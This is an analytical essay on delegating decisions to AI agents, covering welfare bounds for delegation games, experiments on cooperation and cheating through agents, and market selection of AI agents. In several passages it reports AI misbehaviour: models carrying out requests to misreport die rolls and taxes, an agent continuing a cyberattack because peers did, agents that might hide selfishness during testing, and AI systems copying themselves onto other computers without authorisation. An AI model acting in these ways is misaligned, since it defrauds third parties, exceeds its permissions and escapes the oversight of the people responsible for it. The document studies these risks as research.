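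Small errors can compound in a similar way. Suppose two agents each choose between X, Y and Z, and X is always the best reply. If both choose X, each gets 1. If the other agent chooses Y, X is worth 0.01, Y is worth 0.0099 and Z is worth nothing. An agent with a capability of 99% may stay with Y as long as the other does. Given the other's choice, each loses only 0.0001 by choosing Y instead of X, but each gets 0.0099 instead of the 1 it would get if both chose X.

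Errors do less harm in many other games. In the vehicles' game, they cannot push the guaranteed average below 3 as long as one vehicle has a capability of at least 0.8. A mistake can even help, because a vehicle that wrongly takes the beachfront reduces congestion on the autobahn.

### A limit on the principals' loss

The paper's main theorem limits how far the principals' welfare can fall below its maximum. With n principals, their loss is at most

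(4K/n)·Σ pᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r·[(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w★ − w₀)] + R.

- The sum covers misalignment. Each agent's shortfall from perfect alignment counts in proportion to pᵢ, the strength of its principal's preferences. K is a constant that converts distances between preferences into differences in payoffs.
- The difference w₀ − w_ε is the damage from individual errors.
- The product (1 − CC)(w★ − w₀) is the part of the possible gain from cooperation that the agents fail to achieve.
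- The factor r converts the agents' payoffs into the principals'. It lies between the smallest and largest ratios of a principal's strength of preference to its agent's.
- The remainder R arises when those ratios differ. It is zero if they are all equal, or, with a suitable choice of r, if all the agents have the same preferences.

The proof replaces the principals' payoffs with the agents' and adds a term for the difference, which gives the sum. It then bounds how far the agents' welfare can fall below its maximum.

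If Ash and Birch have perfectly aligned agents that make no errors, only the cooperation term remains. With w★ = 0 and w₀ = −6, the average loss is at most 6(1 − CC). The loss is 6 if the agents do not cooperate at all, as happens in the prisoner's dilemma, and at most 3 if they achieve half of the possible gain.

Suppose Ash's agent has exactly Ash's preferences but gives every gain and loss three times the weight Ash does, while Birch's agent uses the same weights as Birch. If the agents cooperate to maximise their own total, they will accept a change that gives Ash 1 and costs Birch 2. The agents' total rises by 1, but Ash and Birch's total falls by 1. Perfectly aligned and capable agents therefore guarantee only a Pareto optimal outcome for the principals, not the highest average.

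Collective alignment limits the gap between maximal and ideal welfare, which even perfect cooperation cannot close. For Ash and Birch, maximal welfare is 0 and ideal welfare is 1, because each would most like to be the only one delegating.

Sourbut and colleagues describe control and cooperation as both necessary and sufficient for good outcomes. But control and cooperation are necessary only to guarantee good outcomes, since the theorem limits how large the loss can be and does not predict its actual size. Two misaligned vehicles can still happen to choose the roads their passengers prefer.

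### Testing the limit in random games

To test these results, Sourbut and colleagues generated random delegation games with about ten possible outcomes. They varied one measure from 0 to 1 while holding the other three at 0.9, with 25 games at each step. In each game, they averaged the principals' welfare over all outcomes that agents with the chosen capabilities might produce. For computational reasons, they considered only agents that do not randomise their choices.

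The principals' welfare rose with each of the four measures. Alignment mattered more than capability, which Sourbut and colleagues attribute to coordination being easy in small games. The general pattern held with up to 1,000 outcomes and with other values for the fixed measures, but the theorem's limit became less precise in larger games and when the fixed measures were low.

The simulations draw payoffs at random, and these may not resemble the payoffs of competing firms, so the results do not show which measure matters most in a real market.

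The measures are also hard to estimate from behaviour. In games with up to 10,000 outcomes, Sourbut and colleagues could infer alignment from samples much more accurately than capability. Someone who sees only what the agents achieved does not know what better or worse choices would have produced. Observers also need to see the agents act both separately and together to tell how well each does alone and how well they cooperate.

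### When principals can refuse to delegate

The main gap in this model is that it assumes every principal has already delegated. We can use it to study how alignment affects principals who have delegated, but not whether better alignment leads more principals to delegate. Sourbut and colleagues suggest extending the model to let principals act.

The illustrative model can include this choice. Let *m* now be what a principal loses by delegating because its agent pursues somewhat different goals. Delegating then pays privately if

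b − *m* + g > H/n,

and harms the group if

b − *m* < H.

Principals who can refuse will do so if *m* is large enough. Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins (2024), in *Generative AI as Economic Agents*, likewise let users decide whether to consult an AI whose goals may differ from theirs. In one of their examples, the AI gives only accurate information, but its training rewards it for seeming helpful at the time. It may therefore overemphasise a product's surprising features, and a rational user can gain nothing from the advice. If consulting the AI took any time, that user would do better without it.

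With b = 2, g = 3, H = 8 and two lenders, a lender does better by delegating only if *m* is below 1. If *m* = 2, both lenders keep review and get 0. If better training lowers *m* to 0.5, both delegate and get 2 − 0.5 − 8 = −6.5. Each agent now serves its lender better, but both lenders are worse off. Lowering *m* to zero raises their payoffs only to −6.

This result depends on H staying the same. Now suppose that all the shared harm comes from misaligned agents and that H = 4*m*.

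| Misalignment cost, *m* | Game if H stays at 8 | Payoff to each lender | Game if H = 4*m* | Payoff to each lender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Harmony | 0 | Harmony | 0 |
| 1.5 | Harmony | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma | −5.5 |
| 0.5 | Prisoner's dilemma | −6.5 | Prisoner's dilemma | −0.5 |
| 0 | Prisoner's dilemma | −6 | Deadlock | 2 |

If alignment lowers H, the lenders still pass through a prisoner's dilemma, and they enter it sooner because each bears less harm from its own delegating. But further improvement ends the dilemma once *m* is below 0.4, because both lenders are then better off delegating than keeping review.

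Which case is more realistic depends on what causes the shared harm. If Ash and Birch no longer need loan officers, the pool of trained reviewers shrinks no matter how faithful the agents are. Better alignment would not reduce that part of H, but it would reduce the part that comes from agents hiding bad loans or misleading examiners. Most real cases probably involve both kinds of harm, so better alignment could lower H without bringing it below b − *m*.

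Lenders may also delegate only some of their tasks. Suppose the private benefit b is spread evenly from 0 to 10 across a lender's tasks, while g, H and *m* are the same for every task. With g = 3 and H = 8, each lender delegates the tasks with b above 1 + *m*, although the two lenders would do best together if they delegated only those with b above 8 + *m*.

| Misalignment cost, *m* | Tasks each lender delegates | Best share for both lenders | Over-delegation |
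|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 0% | 50 points |
| 2 | 70% | 0% | 70 points |
| 0 | 90% | 20% | 70 points |

Here better alignment always increases delegation. It widens the gap between the amount each lender delegates and the amount that would be best for the pair only while that best amount is zero. After that, it raises both amounts equally fast, as a larger wage saving does in the layoff trap.

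### Can a misaligned agent help?

An agent that faithfully serves its principal also carries on that principal's conflicts with others. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that agents aligned only with a single user can act at the expense of wider social interests, even when no one deliberately misuses them. An agent that considers more than its principal's interests might therefore produce a better result for the principals as a group.

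Suppose Ash and Birch let their agents decide which files a loan officer must read. With the usual payoffs and H = 8, Ash's agent raises Ash's payoff by 1 and lowers Birch's by 7 if it skips review. An agent perfectly faithful to Ash would skip it, but one that valued Birch's payoff at more than a seventh of Ash's would ask for review. If both agents gave the other lender's payoff that much weight, each lender would get 0, instead of the −6 each gets when both agents skip review.

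Only a particular kind of misalignment produces the improvement. An agent that wanted to approve as many loans as possible would also skip review, and might approve worse loans. In the vehicle example, misalignment created the conflict. Immorlica and colleagues note that misalignment can have good or bad strategic effects, so an accidental difference in goals is not a reliable remedy.

A lender also wouldn't want to keep the considerate agent. Whatever Birch's agent does, Ash gains 1 by replacing its own with a faithful one. Birch can do the same, which brings back the prisoner's dilemma. Considerate agents would help as long as neither lender could replace or retrain them, for example because every available product had the same restrictions.

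### Evidence from groups of AI agents

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) distinguishes three failures among AI agents. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to reach an outcome that would have been better for all of them. In collusion, agents cooperate where they should compete. Collusion shows a limit of the welfare measure above, which counts only the principals' welfare. Agents that colluded to keep loan prices high would have a high collective capability by that measure, even though borrowers would pay more.

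Hammond and colleagues demonstrated miscoordination with two driving models based on GPT-3.5. They trained one on American rules, under which drivers move right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on Indian rules, under which they move left. After this training, the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for the original models.

In GovSim, a 2024 benchmark, AI agents fish in a shared lake, graze animals on common pasture or manage industrial pollution. Even with the best of the 15 models tested, the resource survived in only 54% of cases. Much stronger models now exist, so that figure is a poor guide to what current agents would do. But greater ability would not by itself remove a conflict between principals.

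More recently, *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 business consulting and software development tasks. The teams achieved the business goals better but followed their ethical specifications less well. According to Anthropic, where the lead researchers work, the software teams split the work into parts that individual agents solved in isolation, and no agent tracked the ethical goal for the whole system. Agents that took ethics into account also failed to correct those that did not.

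In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) cites this and other studies to argue that aligned agents can form misaligned groups. In one study, agents that tended to conform moved a whole population towards the opposite of their own default opinions. In another, private communication led agents with a shared objective to pursue conflicting goals. Großmann also quotes an agent involved in a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". The agent recognised that the attack was outside its intended task but continued, partly because other agents were doing the same.

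Großmann concedes that none of the studies establishes that the individual agents were perfectly aligned beforehand, so some of the failures may come from existing flaws that interaction made worse. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team raises the similar possibility that harmless quirks in individual agents could add up to unwanted results. The prisoner's dilemma result does not depend on this evidence, because it follows from the principals' payoffs alone.

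Shen and colleagues' study suggests how misaligned agents and failed cooperation could reinforce each other, although it does not measure conflict between rival principals because the agents in each team worked towards a common task. Suppose a team of agents raises a lender's private benefit b from 2 to 3, but its neglect of wider goals raises the shared harm H from 8 to 9.5. Each lender's gain from delegating then rises from 1 to 1.25, while the payoff when both delegate falls from −6 to −6.5.

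## Experiments on delegating to machines in social dilemmas

Most of the models above assume that principals and agents choose whatever benefits them most. Experiments can show how they actually behave. The experiments below test whether agents cooperate once people use them, but not whether using them weakens shared oversight.

### Programming a car in advance

De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2019), in *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines*, studied a prisoner's dilemma about air conditioning in self-driving cars. Participants could leave the air conditioning on for their own comfort or turn it off to help the environment. The first experiment had 96 American participants, according to Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* Each made the choice ten times in a group of four. Half decided on the spot, and the other half programmed their cars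 in advance. Those who programmed their cars were significantly more likely to turn the air conditioning off.

USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019) describes a series of experiments with 1,225 participants in total. De Melo and colleagues conclude that selfish short-term rewards become less prominent when people program a machine. Cosmos' *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition* reports that programming increased cooperation regardless of participants' social values, and even when they could change their original choices. *The Influence of Automation and Culture on Human Cooperation* also found more cooperation when people programmed a car in advance.

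### Agents that help a group avoid a loss

Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022) used a threshold game in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*. Six players start with 40 units each, and each player contributes 0, 2 or 4 units to a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120 units, all the players keep what they have left; otherwise, there is a 90% chance that they all lose everything.

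If everyone pays 2 each round, the group exactly reaches the target and each player keeps 20. If one player pays nothing while the other five do this, that player still has 40 at the end, but the group misses the target, which reduces the player's expected payoff to 4. But if nobody else pays, paying is a waste. The game is therefore closer to a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma.

In one treatment, participants chose one of five ready-made agents to play for them. In another, they programmed an agent by setting its first payment and how it would respond to the others' payments. A third treatment mixed people with agents taken from successful groups.

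| Who played | Participants | Groups | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 72 | 12 | 66.7% |
| Ready-made agents | 90 | 15 | 87% |
| Agents programmed by participants | 48 | 8 | 87.5% |
| Three people and three agents | 48 | 16 | 68.8% |

The samples are small. Altogether, 20 of the 23 groups that played only through agents succeeded, compared with 8 of the 12 human groups. If delegation made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in five. The human groups also came from an earlier experiment, so the researchers did not randomly assign participants to human or agent groups.

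The participants' choices of agents provide more direct evidence. The five ready-made agents were named with letters, so their names gave no hint about fairness. Compared with the predictions of an evolutionary model based on human play, participants more often chose the most generous agent and the reciprocating agent, and less often chose the agent that never paid. Of the 48 participants who programmed their own agents, 31% made them pay 2 every round and only 8% made them pay nothing. Another 41% programmed agents to pay when the rest of the group was paying too little.

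Mixed groups of people and agents did no better than all-human groups. In the mixed groups that failed, 80% of the human players thought people had paid more than the agents, although the agents had paid slightly more. Payoffs varied more between participants in all three treatments with agents.

### Commitment, emotion and planning

Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that an agent works as a commitment. Someone who plays in person may plan to pay every round but stop out of anger or fear of betrayal after seeing others pay nothing. An agent keeps following its instructions. This commitment protects participants from their own later impulses, so it doesn't need to influence a rival, unlike the sales bonus in the lending example.

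The experiment did not isolate the effect of emotions, and other evidence suggests that neither a machine nor a binding commitment is essential. Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite an earlier study by de Melo and colleagues in which people acted more fairly through machines. The result was the same when participants stated in advance what they would do in every possible situation, without being told that they were programming anything. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, describe a study in which participants who could revise their agents' instructions still aimed for the target, and a bad first round affected them less than it affected people playing directly.

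These findings suggest that planning ahead accounts for much of the effect. A lender plans ahead in this way when it writes detailed approval rules for its agent, but not when it gives the agent a broad goal and lets it work out the rest.

Han and colleagues also review evolutionary models of delegation, in which successful strategies spread through a population. One model gives a different, tentative explanation for the agents' success in the collective-risk game. It separates people who play directly from people who delegate, because the two groups make errors at different times and in different ways. When delegation succeeds and spreads depends on the balance between players who pay a fair share, players who compensate for others and players who reciprocate. When people can either play directly or delegate, choosing a ready-made agent is best in the long run.

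### Cheating through vague instructions

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) found a much less favourable effect. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or delegated the reporting in one of three ways.

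| How participants reported | Share who were fully honest |
|---|---|
| In person | 95% |
| By telling a machine what to report for each roll | About 75% |
| By choosing example data to train a machine | About 50% |
| By setting a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues argue that vague instructions make cheating feel less wrong, because people can get a machine to lie without telling it to. A second study, with 801 participants, made delegation optional. About half delegated, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern as in the first.

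In a third study, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for both people and AI models to carry out a die-roll task. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and participants did not ask machines to cheat significantly more often than they asked people. Across this task and a similar one about declaring income for tax, people carried out roughly 25–40% of requests for full cheating. The AI models carried out about 95% in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, so these figures may not describe current agents. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions reduced cheating the most.

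Reporting a die roll is not a social dilemma among rivals, because every participant would earn more if everyone cheated than if everyone were honest. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who always reported a six earned 60 cents, whatever anyone else did. This is a deadlock, in the terms used for Ash and Birch. Cheating in the tax task took money from the Red Cross, but the Red Cross was not a player. Its loss resembles the harm to borrowers that an agreement between lenders would not prevent.

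This difference helps reconcile the experiments. In a supplementary study by Köbis and colleagues, participants chose an agent after seeing its past reports, and they preferred dishonest agents. In the collective-risk game, participants who chose from a menu preferred agents that contributed. A selfish agent in that game would have put its owner's money at risk, whereas a dishonest agent in the Köbis study earned more. The air-conditioning experiments are stronger evidence that planning ahead can make people less selfish, because cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma lowers a player's own payoff whatever the others do.

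### Responses to someone else's agent

Delegating can also change how others treat the principal. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) had 2,905 people play five two-player games. In each pair, ChatGPT could decide for one of the players, who still received the payoff.

In the prisoner's dilemma, 56% of participants cooperated when a person decided for the other side, and 49% when ChatGPT decided. In the stag hunt, cooperation fell from 76% to 70%. Personalising ChatGPT to match the other player's preferences did not remove the overall loss in payoffs. Participants who did not know whether they faced a person or ChatGPT behaved much as they did towards people.

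Participants who could delegate did so in 38% of decisions when the other player would know and 41% when they would not. A firm might therefore hide its use of AI to keep others' cooperation, which would also make it harder for rivals and regulators to tell which firms had kept human review.

Very cooperative agents can cause a different problem by making people less cooperative. Han and colleagues describe an evolutionary model in which this happens when people see that the agents around them are cooperative enough. If one principal's agent always protected the common good, another principal might leave the work to that agent.

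### Language models as players

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied AI models acting for simulated users. Three models wrote strategies meant to be either selfish or good for the group, then turned them into code. The programs played three games for 20 rounds. In the public goods game, each player either keeps one unit or contributes it, and the group shares twice the amount contributed. If keeping the unit counts as delegating, this is the basic delegation game with b = 1, g = 0 and H = 2.

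Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of users who had earned more. The table shows the total payoffs on a scale from the worst possible (0%) to the best possible (100%).

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% |

In all three games, selfish instructions became dominant in the large groups. Small groups sometimes contained only cooperative strategies by chance, and other users copied these strategies because they earned a lot. The simulation assumes that users can compare earnings and switch freely, so it describes where imitation leads and does not forecast what real users will do.

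In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had five AI models play 3,950 collective-risk games without human principals. Nearly all the games used the same rules as the human experiment but different levels of risk. Four of the models paid about 20 units each at every risk level above zero. In an earlier experiment, human groups had reached the target in half of their games at a 90% risk and in none at 10%.

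The models' steadiness was not always useful. At a 10% risk, players who pay nothing expect to keep 36 units each, while those who pay their share keep 20. Four of the five models paid even at zero risk, when payments could not help anyone. One of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, cut its zero-risk payments from 20.9 units to 0.3 when told that only its own cash mattered, but it still paid about 20 at a 10% risk. Such cooperation may be a habit and does not show that an agent understands the dilemma.

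Groups can also miss the target because their agents have different habits. Groups made up entirely of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached it. When one Qwen3-235B agent replaced one of the six, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen3-235B usually skipped the last payment. A group could make up for the missed payment only if its other agents paid more than their share.

Huynh and colleagues also simulated imitation and found that a larger population could favour cooperation. When the population was a single group of six, imitation favoured the model that paid least, since whoever pays less than the rest of the group ends up with more. Comparing earnings within a single group has the same effect as the relative gain g. In a population of 30, divided at random into groups of six, imitation favoured a model that paid exactly its share when the risk was 50% or 90%. This does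 not contradict Willis and colleagues, who increased the number of players in each game, whereas Huynh and colleagues kept that number at six and increased the number of agents whose earnings could be compared.

Other experiments also found free-riding and overuse. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) assigned four copies of a model to keep their own electricity supply going from a shared reserve, without telling them to preserve the reserve. They overused it, which defeated their own purpose. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, became free-riders in a public goods game.

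AI players are poor substitutes for people in such research. People usually contribute less to a public good as a game goes on. Only one of the 12 models tested in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reproduced this decline, and seven of the 11 with complete results contributed more at the end than at the start.

### Why these games leave out shared oversight

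In the basic delegation game, delegating itself causes the damage, whereas in these experiments it is only a way of playing. An agent that contributes 2 units to the pool helps the group as much as a person who contributes 2, and the group loses nothing from having fewer people make decisions. The games are also too short for participants to lose the skills needed to check an agent's work.

Willis and colleagues assume that users cannot approve each decision, because agents decide too quickly and too often. People could still read the strategies before using them, but the study does not test whether they would. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) comes closer to the choice that Ash and Birch face. In its bargaining game, participants could act alone, get help from an AI advisor or coach, or hand over a move to an AI delegate whose decision they could not veto. This design can show when people give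 up control, but not how oversight across a market changes when many people do so.

Participants' reluctance to delegate is also weak evidence about firms. Most participants in the collective-risk experiment said they would rather play in person next time, and 74% in the later studies by Köbis and colleagues preferred to do the task themselves. But they gave up little by playing in person (b was small in the illustrative model), and no rival could take their customers (g was zero).

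To test the effect on shared oversight, an experiment would have to make unchecked delegation harmful to the other players. For example, participants could run agents that sometimes make mistakes. Each round, participants would decide whether to pay to check their agents, and the group's chance of catching a serious fault could depend on how many had kept checking in earlier rounds. Researchers could then enlarge the group, keeping the total harm from each unchecked decision fixed, to see whether participants stop checking once the group exceeds the critical number, as the illustrative model predicts.

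## Market selection and deliberate choice

Participants in the experiments above chose whether to use an agent. Delegation can also spread through a market without anyone changing their mind. Suppose Ash delegates and Birch keeps review only because their founders had different views of computers. If Ash then grows while Birch shrinks, a larger share of the market's loans goes unreviewed. Economists call this *market selection*. It can have the same result as deliberate choice, but at a different speed and under different conditions.

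### Survival without calculation

The classic account is Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). Economic theory assumed that managers maximise profits, and critics had objected that managers know too little to do so. Alchian agreed, but argued that economists could still predict which firms would last. Firms that make losses disappear, so the survivors are the profitable ones, whatever reasoning led them there. He imagined thousands of drivers leaving Chicago on roads they had picked at random, when only one road had petrol stations. Someone who knew which road that was could predict where to find the drivers who were still moving, even though those drivers had chosen it by chance.

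In *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, Friedman (1953) used selection to defend the assumption that firms maximise their returns. A firm that behaves as if it were maximising will prosper and expand, even if it acts from habit or by chance. A firm that behaves otherwise loses resources and survives only if outsiders keep supplying more. Friedman therefore gave little weight to what business people say about their decisions, and compared asking them to asking octogenarians how they account for their long lives.

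### The replicator equation

The *replicator equation* describes how the mix of types in a population changes when some types grow faster than others. Let x be the share of the market held by lenders that delegate. Let f_D and f_R be the factors by which delegating and careful lenders grow in a year. Next year's share is

x·f_D / (x·f_D + (1 − x)·f_R).

It follows that the ratio of delegating to careful lending, x/(1 − x), grows by a factor of f_D/f_R every year.

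Suppose delegators start with 10% of the market and have a 5% annual growth advantage, so f_D/f_R = 1.05. For delegators to hold 90%, the ratio of their market share to everyone else's must rise from 1/9 to 9. This 81-fold increase takes ln 81/ln 1.05, or about 90 years.

| Yearly growth advantage of delegators | Years to go from 10% to 90% of the market |
|---|---|
| 1% | 442 |
| 5% | 90 |
| 20% | 24 |
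| 50% | 11 |

Few firms keep the same habits for 90 years, so a small advantage is unlikely to transform a market through selection alone. For selection to transform the market in five years, delegators would have to outgrow careful lenders by a factor of 2.4 every year. If delegation spreads that fast, lenders are probably choosing it or copying each other.

### Why selection ignores shared harm

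A lender that calculates compares two possible results for itself. Selection depends instead on the difference between two lenders in the same market. In the illustrative model, every lender bears the same share of the damage from each act of delegating, so the shared harm H cancels out of that difference. A delegating lender's payoff exceeds a careful rival's by

b + g·n/(n − 1),

however large H is.

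This can lead to delegation that no lender would choose. With two lenders, b = 2, g = 3 and H = 12, the game was harmony. If Ash delegates anyway, it gets −1 instead of 0, but Birch gets −9. If growth depends on payoffs, Ash's market share rises because it has harmed Birch much more than itself. Biologists call such behaviour *spite*.

Losses that fall only on the delegating lender do affect selection, because they reduce b. If Ash's agent approves enough bad loans, Ash will shrink, although this may take years. A town with two careful lenders also does better than a town with two delegating ones, so investors who moved their money between towns could favour restraint.

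### When markets do not select the best adapted

Both evolutionary economists and defenders of profit maximisation claim Alchian's article as support, according to *One analogy can hide another* (2009). On the evolutionary side, Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter's *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982) describes firms as following routines that they change slowly and after only a limited search. A market can select only among routines that some firm already uses, so the best one may never be available. It also rewards what works now, which may not work when conditions change.

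Suppose careful review pays off only in a credit crisis, which comes once in 20 years. If delegators have a 50% growth advantage in ordinary years, they can grow from 10% to 90% of the market before the crisis, leaving few of the lenders best able to handle it.

Lawrence Blume and David Easley tested Friedman's claim mathematically in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (2002). They found that selection favours profit-maximising firms if firms can grow only by reinvesting their earnings, but the economy still may not become efficient. If firms can also raise money from investors, selection may not favour profit maximisers. In *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), Blume and Easley showed that an investor's survival depends on patience as well as accurate beliefs, so one who saves more can outlast one who predicts better.

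*A Tale of Two Classics* accuses Friedman of "naive adaptationism", the assumption that a trait exists because selection favoured it. Traits can persist for other reasons, so each explanation based on selection needs its own evidence. The same applies to delegation, since successful banks' use of AI does not show that they succeeded because of it.

### Hendrycks's argument about AI agents

Alchian and Friedman wrote about selection among firms. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) applies the idea to the AI agents that firms use and argues that the most influential agents will probably be selfish.

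Hendrycks's first premise is that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development. The biologist Richard Lewontin identified three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some types spread faster than others. AI agents plausibly meet all three, since developers build many different agents, base new ones on old ones and copy those that do well. Hendrycks recognises that selection could still be weak or strong. He expects it to be strong if agents change quickly, there are many kinds of them, and companies or countries compete intensely.

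His second premise is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. By "selfish" he means behaviour that helps an agent spread at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends it. An agent instructed not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one instructed never to break it, so it will generally do better. Cooperation also evolves in nature, but Hendrycks doubts that the usual reasons for it would protect people. Animals can benefit from returning favours, for example, but advanced AI agents might eventually need no favours from humans.

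Human oversight also disappears gradually in his scenario. People check their agents carefully at first, then stop after months or years without needing to correct them. Companies that resist this change lose out to those that don't. As a result, even if some developers build safe agents, less scrupulous ones could still take over the market.

The main scholarly objection comes from *The Selfish Machine?* by Boudry and Friederich. They accept that AI agents meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dogs do too, and breeders have made many breeds meek and obedient by controlling which dogs reproduce. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks uses a minimal definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, then draws conclusions that hold only when selection is blind. As long as people decide which agents to copy, they can select against selfishness.

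Hendrycks anticipated part of this objection. He argues that competition limits what people can select for, because a company has to choose the agents that keep it competitive. He also warns that an agent could hide its selfish tendencies during testing. Boudry and Friederich reply that an agent with a motive to hide its selfishness must already be selfish, so the argument risks being circular.

Boudry and Friederich add that competition has made some dangerous technologies safer. Airlines compete partly on safety, and security failures exposed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Regulation also made flying safer, but Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft because it has more uses and its developers understand it less well.

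Much of this disagreement depends on what buyers of AI agents want and can observe. Ash will reject an agent that it catches cheating Ash, but it has less reason to reject a fast, cheap one that weakens the oversight Ash shares with Birch. Boudry and Friederich warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", since people also breed dogs to fight. Their objection therefore weakens the claim that agents will evolve to turn on their owners, but owners can still harm each other through the agents they choose.

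Control over copying might also fail. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control which AI systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection happens in an open environment. Boudry responded that they overstated how close the danger was. *Reply to Boudry* (2026) argues that even breeding can go wrong, because breeders judge complex systems by their behaviour and tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. It also cites an experiment in which AI systems made unauthorised copies of themselves by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry acknowledge that this copying did not result from evolution, but it could make uncontrolled evolution possible. Boudry and Friederich agree that agents competing and reproducing without human control would be a grave danger.

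### Evolutionary models of AI races

The computer scientist The Anh Han and several co-authors model selection among AI developers in *To Regulate or Not* (2020). Teams that skip safety precautions work s times as fast as safe teams, but have a probability p of losing everything in a disaster. Teams tend to copy strategies that earn more. The experiment on falling behind in a race, described earlier, used a game of this kind.

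The conditions are simplest when the prize for finishing first is much larger than any other cost or benefit. Divide the prize by the time a safe team needs to finish, and call the result 1. Two safe teams each have an even chance of winning, and an unsafe team always beats a safe one. The payoffs per unit of time are

T = (1 − p)s, R = 1/2, P = (1 − p)s/2, S = 0.

Teams do better if all are safe than if all are unsafe when

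p > 1 − 1/s.

But if half the teams are unsafe to begin with, unsafe behaviour spreads whenever T + P exceeds R + S, which means that

p < 1 − 1/(3s).

Between these two values, selection leads to an outcome that is worse for all the teams. If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, this happens at any risk between 33% and 78%.

| Risk of disaster, with s = 1.5 | Game | What spreads from an even mix |
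|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Deadlock | Unsafe behaviour, which leaves the teams better off |
| 33% to 67% | Prisoner's dilemma | Unsafe behaviour |
| 67% to 78% | Stag hunt | Unsafe behaviour |
| Above 78% | Stag hunt | Safe behaviour |

In a stag hunt with a 70% risk, safe behaviour spreads only if more than about 82% of teams are safe at the start.

A higher risk of disaster puts unsafe teams at a disadvantage here because each team bears the harm from its own disaster. If a disaster hurt every team equally, it would not affect which teams did better, just as H does not affect which lender grows faster.

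Han and colleagues note in their 2026 review of such research that existing models concentrate on races in which the winner takes all or most of the gains. In practice, AI systems may coexist by serving different uses at different prices. The models also neglect users, whose trust can affect which developers succeed. Both gaps matter for lenders, which share a market and depend on their borrowers' trust. Comparing growth rates is still a valid method for lenders, but the percentages in the table don't apply to them.

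### Where selection is weak

Selection spreads delegation only if careful principals lose ground to their rivals. States rarely disappear this way, because a slow ministry does not go bankrupt and conquest has seldom eliminated a country since 1945. Leaders may still delegate because they fear falling behind, but that is a deliberate choice. Hendrycks's own examples include such a choice, in which decision-makers in a war give AI weapons more autonomy despite a 10% chance of losing control of them, because they expect certain defeat otherwise.

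A monopoly has no rival that can outgrow it, so it can keep human review even if it is expensive, though it may still drop review to save money. In a regulated profession, a firm that skips required checks may lose its licence before it can take customers from careful firms. This protection works only if regulators can tell real review from a quick signature.

Patient owners can keep a less profitable firm growing. Suppose Ash earns 10% a year on its capital and reinvests half its earnings, so it grows by 5%. Birch earns only 7% because it pays for review, but its owners reinvest nine tenths of that, so it grows by 6.3%. A charitable foundation or a wealthy family could also cover a careful lender's losses, which is the outside support Friedman mentioned.

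Principals who keep review regardless of cost might influence others. Han and colleagues describe models in which a small fraction of artificial agents that always cooperate stabilises cooperation in a population. How much these agents help depends on the strength of selection. Careful lenders with patient owners could play a similar role if other lenders copied them, but the models do not cover this case.

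Customers who pay for human review can remove the growth advantage of lenders that delegate. In the earlier two-lender example with H = 8, both lenders would choose careful review only if it won a lender more than 1 from its rival. A careful lender would outgrow a delegating one only if careful review won it more than 4. Customer demand may therefore be strong enough to persuade calculating lenders to choose careful review, but too weak for a careful lender to keep up with a rival that delegates anyway.

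### Telling the two routes apart

The market's overall rate of delegation does not show how delegation spread. Suppose Ash and Birch are the same size, Ash delegates 80% of its decisions and Birch delegates 20%. The overall rate is 50%. It can rise to 62% in either of these ways:

| | Ash's market share | Ash delegates | Birch delegates | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 50% | 80% | 20% | 50% |
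| After selection alone | 70% | 80% | 20% | 62% |
| After a change of practice alone | 50% | 80% | 44% | 62% |

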